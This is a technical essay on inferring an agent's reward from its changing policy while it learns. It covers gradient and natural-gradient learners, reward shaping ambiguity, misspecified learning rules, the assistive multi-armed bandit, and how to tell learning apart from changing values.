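| One gradient step, η known | Both gaps | Reward up to shaping |
| One gradient step, η unknown | Ratio of the gaps | Reward up to shaping and scale |

### Why rare actions are hard to measure

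Dividing by π(a) also multiplies any error in the observed change by 1/π(a). The next table covers Alice from the example and a learner that has nearly finished learning. In both cases, Bob's measurement of each change in score is off by 0.01.

| Arm | Early probability | Early change | Error in advantage | Late probability | Late change | Error in advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.150 | 0.10 | 0.980 | 0.029 | 0.01 |
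| 2 | 0.60 | 0.300 | 0.02 | 0.015 | −0.015 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.30 | −0.450 | 0.03 | 0.005 | −0.015 | 2.00 |

Late in learning, the scores of arms 2 and 3 fall by almost the same amount, although arm 3's reward is lower by 2. To tell them apart, Bob would have to divide each arm's drop in score by its small probability, and his error for arm 3 would then be as large as the difference he is looking for. The bandit lower bound also implies that rarely chosen arms are hard to judge, but because of what the learner knows rather than the observer's measurements.

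The problem is worse if Bob has only recorded choices, because he then has to estimate both policies from them. With 10,000 choices from each of Alice's first two policies, his estimate of the gap between arms 1 and 2 has a standard error of about 0.37, while the gap is 1. With 20,000 choices from the soft-optimal expert, the standard error would be about 0.016. Bob would need roughly 500 times as many choices from the learner to match that. Larger learning steps would narrow this difference, but an expert who makes mistakes in a known way can be a much better source of data than a learner.

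The most useful updates come early. Mei and colleagues proved that the gap between the reward this kind of learner gets and the most it could get shrinks like 1/t after t steps, and no faster, and the updates shrink with it. Ramponi and colleagues note that a learner makes only a finite number of improvements before it reaches an optimal policy, so the observer may need more data about each one.

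Updates can be small even when the learner still has much to learn. Mei and colleagues give an example with rewards 5, 4 and 4. If the learner picks the best arm 2% of the time and splits the rest almost evenly between the other two, it earns about 0.98 less per round than it would from the best arm, yet no score changes by more than 0.02 at η = 1. Bob could easily mistake this learner for an expert who is indifferent between the two arms it keeps choosing.

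### What the policies in between add

The natural policy gradient is a variant that corrects for how strongly each score affects the policy. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that, for softmax policies, it multiplies each probability by the exponential of a constant times the advantage. With a single state this amounts to

πₖ₊₁(a) = πₖ(a) exp(ηr(a)) / Zₖ

where Zₖ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

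ln πₖ₊₁(a) − ln πₖ(a) = ηr(a) − ln Zₖ

The change no longer contains π(a) as a factor, so Bob doesn't have to divide by it. He still needs many observations to estimate the logarithm of a small probability.

When he adds up K of these equations, every policy except the first and last cancels:

ln π_K(a) − ln π₀(a) = Kηr(a) − (ln Z₀ + … + ln Z_{K−1})

The bracket is the same for every arm. Here are four steps from Alice's starting policy with η = 0.5:

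| Step | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 | ln(arm 1 / arm 2) | ln(arm 2 / arm 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −1.79 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.13 | −1.29 | 1.69 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.04 | −0.79 | 2.69 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.01 | −0.29 | 3.69 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.004 | 0.21 | 4.69 |

From the first and last rows, Bob sees rises of 2 and 4. He divides them by Kη = 2 to get the gaps, 1 and 2. Any other pair of rows gives the same answer, so if he knows the policies exactly, he learns nothing more about the reward from the three in between.

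They do let him test the rule. Each of the last two columns must rise by the same amount at every step or, if the step size varies, the two columns' increases must stay in a ratio of 1 to 2. A plain gradient learner with η = 1 would fail this test almost immediately, since ln(arm 1 / arm 2) changes by −0.15, −0.04 and 0.02 over its first three steps. An observer who saw only the first and last of those policies would have no sign that the rule had failed, and would conclude that arm 2 is better than arm 1.

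Bob also can't tell from two snapshots whether Alice has finished learning. Her policy after four steps is exactly the optimum of the penalised objective used to train language models, with β = 1/(Kη) = 0.5. He needs a later snapshot to find out whether she has stopped there or is still learning to pick arm 1 every time.

If Bob has to estimate the policies, the intermediate ones help him infer the reward a little better, because he can fit a line through all five points. If the errors at each point are independent and equally large, the variance of the slope is 20% lower than if he used only the two ends. But if he could choose when to collect a fixed number of observations, he would get a better estimate by collecting them all at the two ends.

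### Several states

With more than one state, the Q-value takes the place of the reward. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) writes the step as

πₖ₊₁(a|s) ∝ πₖ(a|s) exp(ηQₖ(s,a))

where Qₖ belongs to the current policy. The intermediate policies still cancel from the left side of the sum, but the right side is now η(Q₀ + … + Q_{K−1}), and each Q-value depends on the policy at that step. *Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration* (2021) describes learners that compute their next policy from exactly such a running total. For an observer, the total mixes the values of good and bad policies.

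In the earlier game, Alice can open safely for 3, or take a risk that leads to a second move worth 4 if she plays it well and 0 if she doesn't. At both moves she starts with a 50% chance of choosing each option, with γ = 0.9, η = 1 and no entropy bonus. The risky opening is worth 1.8 at first, so the first step moves her away from it. By the second step she usually plays the second move well, so the risky opening is worth 3.54 and she starts to move back toward it.

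| Step | Value of risky opening minus safe opening | Probability of risky opening after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.20 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

If Bob compares only the first policy with the one after step 2, the risky opening seems worse by an average of 0.33 per step. To interpret this number, he needs to know Alice's policy in between. He can calculate it in such a short game by working backwards from the second move, whose reward gap is the same at every step because nothing follows it. If the environment has loops, the missing policies depend on the unknown rewards everywhere, and the equations become nonlinear and may have more than one solution. Comparing two consecutive policies avoids this problem, because the Q-values of a known policy are linear in the rewards. One such pair is enough to find the reward up to shaping, and further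 pairs are useful only for testing the rule or averaging out errors.

For a plain gradient learner, each change in score is also multiplied by the share of time the learner spends in that state, so Bob has to divide by two numbers that may both be small. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* gives an extreme case, a long chain of states with a reward only at the far end. If the learner picks the forward action less than a quarter of the time in every state, the gradient shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain. The policy hardly changes, and Bob learns almost nothing about the reward even though the learner still has nearly everything left to learn.

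### Shaping leaves every update unchanged

Under a shaped reward, the expected return of every policy becomes

J'(π) = J(π) + E[f(s₀)]

The added term doesn't depend on the policy, so its gradient is zero. A learner with the shaped reward takes exactly the same sequence of steps as one with the original reward. The same holds for soft improvements, so Jacq and colleagues can use extra updates only to reduce noise.

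This is consistent with the toy game, in which shaped rewards made Alice grab pieces at first. She had to discover the penalty on the following move, whereas an exact gradient already takes it into account.

Learners that update from individual experiences can reveal more. The basic REINFORCE rule scales each update by the reward Alice just received. If every arm's reward were 10 higher, a single pull of arm 2 would change her scores six times as much, since its reward would be 12 instead of 2, but the average update would stay the same. Bob could detect this if he saw the effect of each pull separately. But learners usually subtract a baseline, a running estimate of the average reward, and a baseline that started 10 higher would hide the difference. This is another form of Wiewiora's result about initial Q-values.

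The reward is also ambiguous when it depends on where an action leads. Suppose one of Alice's moves involves a fair coin. A reward of 2 for heads and nothing for tails has the same average as a reward of 1 either way, so exact updates are the same for both. But with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the move is worth 1.8 under the first reward and 1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that this kind of error has no limit. If the new dynamics of an action differ from the old, then for any average value, some reward fits the old data perfectly and gives the action that value under the new dynamics.

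### What narrows the reward down

Adding another kind of data from the same environment usually doesn't help, because most sources leave similar ambiguities, as Skalse and colleagues observe. Bob gains nothing by combining Alice's exact updates with the choices of a soft-optimal expert, since neither determines the shaping. To determine it, he needs an assumption about the reward or a change in the environment.

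LOGEL makes such an assumption by restricting the reward to features that can't express shaping. Another option is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues worked out when this is enough to identify the reward from soft-optimal experts, and their results carry over to exact updates because these leave the same ambiguity. In a deterministic environment, call two states linked if there is some state from which the agent can reach either one in a single move. The reward is then identifiable up to a constant exactly when chains of these links connect all the states.

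This can fail on a chessboard where every move takes the agent to a neighbouring square, so the colours alternate. At γ = 0.9, Bob could add 0.9 to the reward of every white square and subtract 1 from every black one. The 0.9 added on a white square cancels the discounted 1 subtracted on the next black square. The return therefore changes only by an amount that depends on the starting colour, and the learner's updates stay the same. Jacq and colleagues did recover a state-only reward in their grid world, but a deterministic environment isn't enough by itself to guarantee this.

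A known time limit can also help identify the reward. An expert's choices on the last move of a game reflect only the immediate rewards and any known final payoff. Choices made with more moves left then show how the positions compare. Cao and colleagues proved that a soft-optimal expert's policies for each number of remaining moves can identify a reward up to a constant, as long as the reward doesn't change over time. Their proof also requires that the agent can reach every state in the same number of moves, and that its possible routes divide their time among the states in sufficiently different ways.

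The remaining option is to observe the same reward under a different discount factor or different dynamics. In the toy game, the shaped reward's bonus for grabbing the piece and its later penalty cancel only at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.5, holding the centre is better by 0.5 under the true reward but only by 0.1 under the shaped one, so the two rewards produce different updates.

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states Cao and colleagues' condition in terms of shaping. The reward remains ambiguous if the same change to it counts as non-trivial shaping in both environments. This happens on the chessboard even with two discount factors, because a different f produces the same bonus and charge at γ = 0.5. To resolve the ambiguity, Bob would have to see the learner on a different board, such as one where a move can leave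 it on the same square.

Cao and colleagues tested the idea on a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions, using exact soft-optimal policies. When they used only the policy for γ = 0.95, all six runs found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but didn't match the true reward. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, the runs recovered the reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller.

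Those two discount factors are very far apart. Cao and colleagues warn that the calculation can greatly amplify errors in the estimated policies if the equations for the two environments are nearly redundant. If Alice's family adopts a new house rule halfway through her training, Bob can compare her updates before and after it, but a rule that barely changes the game will leave him almost as uncertain as before.

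## What happens when the assumed learning rule is wrong

Alice's first gradient step on the three-arm problem changes her scores by 0.15, 0.30 and −0.45. If Bob knows that she follows the plain gradient, he divides these changes by her probabilities and gets the right rewards. If he thinks she follows the natural gradient, he skips the division and reads the changes as advantages. He then concludes that arm 2 is 0.15 better than arm 1, when it is 1 worse. More data from the same two policies would make him more confident in this conclusion without correcting it.

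The true update multiplies each arm's advantage by the probability that Alice picks that arm, while the rule Bob assumes leaves this probability out. Probabilities are positive, so he still learns which arms are better than Alice's current average. He can misrank two arms only if both are above that average or both are below it. Arm 1's advantage is three times arm 2's, but Alice picks arm 2 six times as often, so Bob ranks them in the wrong order.

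### Updates that rescale the gradient

Ramponi and colleagues accept that a learner may not follow the plain gradient, but their error bounds for LOGEL assume that it does. Suppose the true step is the gradient multiplied by a matrix P:

Δₜ = αₜ P ∇ψₜ ω

Putting this into LOGEL's regression formula gives

ω̂ = ( Σₜ αₜ² ∇ψₜᵀ∇ψₜ )⁻¹ ( Σₜ αₜ² ∇ψₜᵀ P ∇ψₜ ) ω

If P only multiplies every gradient by the same positive number, the two brackets cancel up to that number, and only the scale is wrong. Otherwise, the error mixes the weights together, and extra steps don't remove it.

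In the simplest case, each feature affects its own policy parameters. If P triples the steps for the capture parameters and leaves the others alone, true weights of 1 for captures and 2 for the centre are inferred as 3 and 2. The inferred weights have the right signs but the wrong order. The order of two positive weights is guaranteed to be right only if P changes their ratio by a factor smaller than the ratio of the larger weight to the smaller.

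In general, if P never turns an uphill step into a downhill one, multiplying the regression equation by ω shows that

Σₜ αₜ² gₜ · (∇ψₜ ω̂) = Σₜ αₜ² gₜᵀ P gₜ > 0

where gₜ = ∇ψₜω is the true gradient. On balance over the observed steps, then, the inferred reward pushes the policy in a direction that also raises the true return. That is some comfort, but it doesn't guarantee that the two rewards have the same best action.

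The natural gradient is a rescaling of this sort. Suppose Alice uses it, starting from probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and Bob applies LOGEL. He divides by probabilities when he shouldn't, and concludes that arm 2 is better than arm 1 by 1.1. If all three probabilities were equal, the two rules would differ only in scale, so the choice of rule matters more as the policy becomes less uniform.

### Momentum, step sizes, bonuses and false beliefs

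With momentum, a learner keeps moving partly in the direction of its earlier steps:

Δₜ = μΔₜ₋₁ + αgₜ

An observer who ignores the first term attributes old gradients to the current policy. This only changes the scale if the gradient stays the same, but the gradient changes in Alice's two-step game. Under natural-gradient updates, the risky opening is at first worse than the safe one by 1.20, then better by 0.54 once she has learned to play the second move. With μ = 0.9, her second update shifts the log-odds by 0.54 − 0.9 × 1.20 = −0.54, so Bob sees her move further away from the risky opening even though it is now better. If he has three consecutive policies, he can easily correct for this by subtracting μ times the previous step from the latest one. If he doesn't know μ, he can add the previous step to the regression as another explanatory variable.

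Assuming the wrong learning rate is harmless if the true rate is constant. If the true rate shrinks and the observer doesn't notice, features that matter late in training look less important than they are. Suppose Alice's early updates involve only captures and have a learning rate of 0.3, while her late updates involve only the centre and have a rate of 0.1. If Bob assumes a rate of 0.3 throughout, he gives the centre a third of its true weight. Fitting a separate rate to each update, as LOGEL can, doesn't help, because a low rate and a low weight predict the same updates. To distinguish them, Bob needs some updates that involve both features.

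Exploration bonuses, like the one in UCB, also bias the estimate. If hₜ is the gradient of the expected bonus, the observer's estimate becomes

ω̂ = ω + ( Σₜ αₜ² ∇ψₜᵀ∇ψₜ )⁻¹ ( Σₜ αₜ ∇ψₜᵀ αₜhₜ )

so part of the bonus ends up in the reward. Take two arms worth 1 and 0.8, with a bonus of 1/√N after N tries. After 100 tries of the first and 4 of the second, their totals are 1.1 and 1.3, and the learner shifts towards the worse arm. After 10,000 and 400 tries they are 1.01 and 0.85. Waiting reduces this error, but the updates that Bob would have to throw away are the large early ones.

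False beliefs about the environment have a similar effect on a learner that plans ahead. If Alice expects next states according to P̂ when the true dynamics are P, an observer who uses the true dynamics infers

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ( E_P̂[V(s')] − E_P[V(s')] )

where V is the value that she assigns to each state. In the toy game, let her believe that grabbing the loose piece leads to the strong position half the time. She then values the grab at 0.45. Bob knows that it always leads to the weak position, so he can explain her interest only by giving captures a reward of 0.45. A learner that relies purely on experience has no such beliefs to get wrong.

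Beginners may also not know all their options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a person who has two bad routes through lava and takes the slightly better one. If a robot wrongly assumes that shorter, safer routes were available, it concludes that the person likes long walks through lava.

### Which errors are harmless for a fixed policy

Most theory on wrong behaviour models concerns an agent whose policy doesn't change. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a behaviour model as a function from rewards to policies. The model is wrong when the observer inverts a different function from the one that produced the agent's policy. They call this error harmless if the inferred reward always has the same optimal policies as the true one, or, more strictly, if the two rewards always rank all policies in the same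 order.

An observer who assumes a Boltzmann policy always finds the right optimal policies as long as the agent tries every action and takes the best ones most often. To get the whole ranking of policies right, the agent must follow a Boltzmann policy, though its β can differ from the assumed one. A soft-optimal model is likewise robust only to a wrong α, and a model that assumes perfect optimality is not robust to any error.

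This helps with experts who make mistakes, but not much with learners. Alice picks arm 1 only 10% of the time and arm 2 60% of the time, so she fails the condition that makes the Boltzmann model safe. Most learners fail it at some point, because a learner who always met it could only learn to be more confident.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. Skalse and Abate state this result for any data computed from a reward, so it also covers exact policy updates, which shaping leaves unchanged. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that even a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee nearly correct results. In 2022 they had presumed that it would give such results.

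Suppose Alice is a perfect player with discount factor γ = 0.9, and Bob assumes 0.89. He might infer a reward function that includes a penalty of 89 for grabbing the piece and a reward of 100 on the following move. Under his discount factor, the grab is worth 0 and holding the centre is best, which matches what he observed. Under hers, the grab is worth −89 + 90 = 1, which is more than the 0.9 from holding the centre.

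For the general result, Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards after removing shaping, scale and other differences that don't affect the ranking of policies. A distance of 0 means the rankings are identical, and 1 means they are opposite. Even an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the dynamics can put the inferred reward about 0.5 from the true one, as far away as a reward that ranks all policies equally. This is a large error, though smaller than their description of such rewards as "nearly orthogonal" implies. Under their formula, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart.

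They also prove that tiny errors in the observed policy can reverse the inferred ranking. Under a Boltzmann policy with β = 1, an agent that values one arm at 0.01 and the other at 0 picks the first arm 50.25% of the time. If the values are swapped, the agent picks that arm 49.75% of the time. Bob would need about 40,000 choices to separate these cases by two standard errors. Because the distance ignores scale, it counts a mix-up as the worst possible error, although acting on it would lose only 0.01 in value per choice.

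These are worst cases, and some of them are easy to exclude. The discount example depends on payments of 100 in a game where a win is worth 1. If Bob only considered payments of at most 1, his error of 0.01 in the discount factor could shift the value of the grab by no more than 0.01. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the candidate rewards in a way like this, but the restricted set must still include the true reward.

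### How large the errors usually are

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too start with a bad case. For any record of continuous actions, such as settings on a dial, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the observer's model predicts but whose reward is very different from the inferred one. They do this by giving the person narrow spikes of probability at exactly the recorded settings. They consider such a person unlikely to exist.

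They then assume that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters θ. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most

(2/c) E[ KL(π_true‖π_model) ]

where c measures the strength of the curvature, and the expectation runs over the states that the person visits. Halving the KL divergence halves the bound, so a better model of behaviour guarantees a smaller worst error. They also bound the divergence in terms of errors in the discount factor or the dynamics. Those bounds are loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the limit on the divergence is 7.3.

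Hong and colleagues trained demonstrators to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, but stopped the training early. The observer assumed the demonstrators were near-optimal, and it inferred the pad's position more accurately the closer they were to finishing training. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity, and trained a policy to imitate them. The observer's model mixed this policy with a near-optimal one, and its estimate of the pad's position improved as the imitation policy's share grew.

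These results are encouraging, but the observer had to infer only one number. It already knew that the player wanted to land on a pad, so it couldn't mistake shaping or a by-product of practice for the goal. The mixture also approaches the correct model by construction, whereas a researcher improving a model of human behaviour has no such guarantee. Skalse and Abate object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, because two rewards can be close together yet rank policies in opposite orders. Much of the disagreement is due to how many rewards the observer considers. Small errors usually stay small when only one number is unknown, but nothing ensures this for an unrestricted reward function.

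For a learner whose rule is only approximately right, Petriconi and colleagues give a bound in their 2026 work on randomised bandit learners. Suppose the learner's choice probabilities are always within ε of those under the assumed rule, and its believed gaps are within ε̃ of the gaps that the assumed rule would produce from the same history. Their error score is then at most

cε × (a term that shrinks as the run gets longer) + ε̃

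where c is the steepest slope of the inverse function over the probabilities that the observer uses. The observer must leave out rounds in which either arm's probability is 2ε or less. For Thompson sampling ε̃ is zero, because the learner updates its beliefs in the assumed way and differs only in how it chooses. If the learner forms its beliefs differently, the second term remains however long the observer watches.

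### Separating the reward from the planner

An observer who doesn't trust any particular rule might try to infer the rule and the reward together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate the two.

A planner here is any function that turns a reward into a policy. A planner and a reward explain a person's behaviour if the planner, given that reward, produces the observed policy. Every reward is part of some explanation, because there is always a planner that produces the observed policy whatever reward it is given. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, since the planner can ignore the reward in those too. An assistant that knows nothing about the reward also has no safe policy. For any policy it follows, there is a reward under which it loses at least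 half of the most that any policy could lose under any reward.

The obvious response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward. Any explanation contains enough information to produce the policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy itself. But three absurd ones are hardly any longer:

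- The person has no preferences and simply follows the policy.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they do, and maximises it.
- The person gets a penalty of 1 for doing whatever they do, and is trying to get as many penalties as possible.

A sensible explanation would also have to specify the person's biases, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what they would pay for chocolate and for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes it longer than the absurd explanations, though they present this as a conjecture. Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't separate a sensible explanation from its mirror image, in which the person has the opposite reward and always tries to minimise it, because the mirror image needs only two extra minus signs.

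The argument depends on the programming language, because one could design a language in which the sensible explanation has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that an ordinary language can express the operations they need, such as finding a maximum or changing a sign, in a few lines. The conjecture is weaker than the mirror-image result because it depends on how complicated human judgements of rationality seem to be.

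Watching Alice learn doesn't solve the problem, because her whole course of learning is a single policy if the state includes everything that has happened so far. She may be getting better at winning, or she may be trying to lose and getting worse at it. LOGEL rules out the second possibility by assuming that her learning rates are positive, which Bob can't observe. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. Bob could test this assumption with payments like those Zhang and colleagues use, since an Alice who tried to minimise her reward would avoid whatever he paid for. But he would still have to assume that she likes being paid.

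In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) looked for weak assumptions that would still let an observer learn the planner from data. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough by itself, because a planner that minimizes the negated reward is just as consistent and behaves identically. So they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows the reward in some of the tasks.

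The planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward and produces a policy. If some rewards are known, the network first learns to imitate the demonstrator on those tasks. The observer then keeps the network fixed and adjusts the reward on each new task until the network's output matches the demonstrator's behaviour. If no rewards are known, the observer pushes the network towards optimal planning and learns the planner and the rewards together. The demonstrators were simulated agents in grid worlds, with biases such as short-sightedness, overconfidence, and giving in to nearby temptations.

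Shah and colleagues found that using a learned planner could infer rewards more accurately than making a wrong assumption about the person. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the gain from learning the bias, even when some rewards were known. They conclude that observers need a middle ground between flexible models and known human biases. The finding partly reflects the planning networks available in 2019. A better network would reduce this loss but would not remove the need for the extra assumptions.

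A bias can help the observer infer rewards if the observer knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person walks away from a hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the observer which one is larger.

### Helping a person who is still learning

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* shows how assuming the wrong learning rule hurts performance when the observer acts on its conclusions. In each round, a person suggests an arm, and a robot pulls either that arm or another one. Only the person sees the reward, and they then suggest the next arm.

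If the person already knows the arms' average rewards and suggests the best arm most often, the robot can pull whichever arm has had the most suggestions. Its total expected regret then stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. With two arms whose average rewards differ by 0.5, and a person who suggests the better one 70% of the time, that regret is at most about 6. A bandit learner on its own can't match this, because its regret keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

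The same robot can fail completely with a learner. Suppose the person suggests whichever arm has paid best so far, and the better arm starts with a few bad payouts. The person stops suggesting it, the robot stops pulling it, and neither ever finds out that it was better. A robot that allows for learning can avoid this by trying every arm occasionally, with less exploration over time, and otherwise pulling the arm the person has suggested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that this robot's average regret goes to zero as long as the person suggests the arm with the best average most often.

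A poor learner can be easier to help than a good one. With rewards of 0 or 1, a person might stay with an arm after a 1 and switch after a 0. A person following this win-stay-lose-shift rule never settles on one arm, so their regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. But each suggestion reveals the reward from the last pull, and the robot can use that information as well as the best possible bandit learner would. More generally, the robot needs to get enough information from the suggestions. With four arms, a robot that picks the wrong one at most 10% of the time needs at least 0.8 bits of information about which arm is best.

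The experiments simulated people choosing among four arms over 50 rounds. Besides win-stay-lose-shift and Thompson sampling, the learning rules included ε-greedy, which picks the best arm so far 90% of the time and otherwise chooses at random; UCL, a noisy upper-confidence rule that psychologists use to model human choices; and the Gittins index, the best possible strategy for a discounted bandit problem. A sixth simulated person, called ε-optimal, knew how good each arm was from the start but sometimes chose at random.

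Chan and colleagues first tested inference alone, after five choices. When the observer assumed the person was ε-optimal, its probability density on the true rewards fell below its starting value for three of the five learners. The density rose for all five when the observer assumed the correct learning rule.

They then trained a robot for each kind of person and paired it with every other kind. The table shows how much total reward the person gained or lost through the robot's help.

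| Actual person | Assumed ε-greedy | Assumed win-stay | Assumed Thompson | Assumed UCL | Assumed Gittins | Assumed ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 2.1 | −0.6 | −2.2 | −2.2 | −0.1 | −4.0 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.9 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −2.2 | −2.0 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| UCL | 1.8 | −1.2 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Gittins index | −1.1 | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.7 | −1.5 |
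| ε-optimal | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | −3.1 | 1.5 |

Treating a learner as someone who already knows the arms did harm in four cases out of five. Assuming the wrong learning rule was less harmful in 16 of the 20 combinations, but it still left the person worse off than no help in 11 of them. The correct rule wasn't always the best assumption. The robot trained for Thompson sampling helped UCL learners slightly more than the one trained for UCL, perhaps because training didn't find the best robot for each case. Even with the correct rule, the robot made the near-perfect Gittins learner perform worse.

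Chan and colleagues' study involved no real people, and they call for research into how people actually learn in such tasks. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) extends the problem to people who avoid risk and lets the robot observe how much each arm's rewards vary.

### Checking the assumed rule

An observer can test a rule by fitting it to some updates and predicting the next one. In the three-arm example, Alice's first plain-gradient step raises ln(P(arm 2) / P(arm 3)) by 0.75. If she followed the natural gradient with a constant step size, her second step would raise it by 0.75 again, but it rises by only 0.47. With 10,000 choices from each of the three policies, this discrepancy is about four standard errors, enough for Bob to reject the rule he assumed. With 1,000 choices from each, it is only 1.3 standard errors.

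A more flexible learning rule is less likely to be wrong, but its errors are harder to detect. If the observer lets the step size vary, for example, he can explain the smaller rise as a smaller step. The only remaining test is the fixed ratio between the two log-odds changes, and even with 10,000 choices per policy, that ratio is off by less than one standard error.

Good predictions are therefore weak evidence for the inferred reward. If Bob forecasts that Alice's third policy will be the same as her second, the average log-probability per choice is 0.013 lower than if he knew the third policy exactly. With the natural-gradient forecast it is only 0.004 lower, even though that forecast comes from rewards that rank the wrong arm first. Bob should also compare the natural-gradient forecast with forecasts from other plausible rules, each fitted to the same early updates. If several rules predict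 about equally well, he can trust only the conclusions on which their rewards agree. No comparison of forecasts can rule out that Alice is trying to lose, because an Alice trying to win with the opposite rewards would lead to exactly the same predictions.

Bob can use simulation to check how much his remaining doubt about the rule matters. He can invent rewards, simulate learners that follow each plausible rule, and apply his method to as much data as he really has. He needs to try every combination of actual and assumed rules, as in the table above, because simulating only the rule he assumes would test his estimates but not his assumption. A robot facing one of those five learners, with no idea which, would have done best on average by assuming ε-greedy, gaining about 0.8 over the 50 rounds. It would have lost about 1.3 by assuming that the person already knew the arms.

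## Telling a learning agent from one whose values are changing

Bob rejected the natural gradient because Alice's odds between arms 2 and 3 moved less than it predicted. In doing so, he assumed that her rewards had stayed the same. He could equally have kept the natural gradient and concluded that she now cared less about the difference between those arms. People change what they want as well as what they know, and a record of behaviour doesn't by itself show which changed.

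### Two explanations for any record

Suppose Bob has a sequence of policies π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, each of which gives every action some chance. He can explain the whole sequence without any learning if he lets the reward at stage t be

rₜ(s,a) = α ln πₜ(a|s)

Each πₜ is then the soft-optimal policy for its own reward. To see this, take the soft Bellman equation for the optimal value V of each state:

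V(s) = α ln Σₐ exp( (rₜ(s,a) + γE[V(s')]) / α )

Setting V = 0 everywhere solves the equation, because the right side is then α ln Σₐ πₜ(a|s) = α ln 1 = 0. The optimal policy picks each action with probability exp((rₜ(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s))/α), which now equals πₜ(a|s). Under this explanation, Alice has always played optimally for the rewards she had at the time, and only those rewards have changed.

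He can also explain the sequence with a reward that never changes, if he assumes a learning rule that moves to the next policy on the list whatever the reward is. Any fixed reward fits the sequence under this rule, which is much like the planner that ignores its reward in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

The choice matters even for a single update. Here are Alice's first two policies on the three-arm problem, with α = 1 for the changing rewards:

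| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Second policy | 0.104 | 0.725 | 0.171 |
| Fixed reward, gradient learner | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Changing reward, first stage | −2.30 | −0.51 | −1.20 |
| Changing reward, second stage | −2.26 | −0.32 | −1.77 |

Bob should pick arm 1 for Alice if she is a gradient learner, and arm 2 if she already knows the arms and her tastes are shifting. To tell which is true, he has to assume limits on what the reward or the learning rule can be, or intervene and see how she responds.

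### Whether one reward makes every update an improvement

A weak restriction is that a learner never gets worse. Bob can then look for a single reward under which each policy beats the one before. With one state, this means finding r such that

r · (πₖ₊₁ − πₖ) > 0 for every k

No such reward exists if Alice reverses herself. Suppose she opens by holding the centre 30% of the time, then 60%, then 30% again, and nothing else about her play changes. If the first change was an improvement, the second undid it. More generally, the test fails exactly when some weighted sum of the changes is zero, where no weight is negative and at least one is positive.

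A reversal is evidence of changing values only if it covers the whole policy. In the earlier two-step game, Alice moved away from the risky opening and then back to it because she had learned to play the second move in the meantime. Her reward stayed the same throughout, and every update improved her policy.

A real learner can fail this test during a temporary decline. One of Hüyük and colleagues' simulated learners approaches the true reward weights until a certain time and then moves part of the way back, although the true weights stay fixed.

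Changing values can also look like learning. Suppose Alice's tastes shift, so that her favourite arm is first arm 3, then arm 2, then arm 1. If we assume fixed rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for arms 1, 2 and 3, she appears to discover a better arm each time.

The test also gets weaker as the number of actions grows. If ten changes among three arms pointed in random directions, one reward would fit them all only about 2% of the time. With eleven arms, one reward would always fit ten such changes, and would fit twenty half the time. In an environment with several states, Bob can apply the test to how often Alice takes each action in each state, but her behavior can then change in far more independent directions. A 7 × 7 grid with three moves has about 98, so a record of a few dozen updates will nearly always pass.

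### Speed, information and new surroundings

The speed of a change alone does not distinguish learning from a change in values, because learning can be sudden and tastes can drift slowly. Another of Hüyük and colleagues' simulated learners weights all features equally for the first half of the record, then learns the true weights at once, as a doctor might on reading a new guideline.

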